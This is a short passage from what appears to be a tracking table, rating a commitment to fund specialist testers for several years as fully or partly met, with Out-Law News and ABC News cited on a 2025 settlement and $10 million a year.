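| Fund specialist testers for several years | Fully | Out-Law News, on the 2025 settlement | Partly | ABC News, on the $10 million a year |
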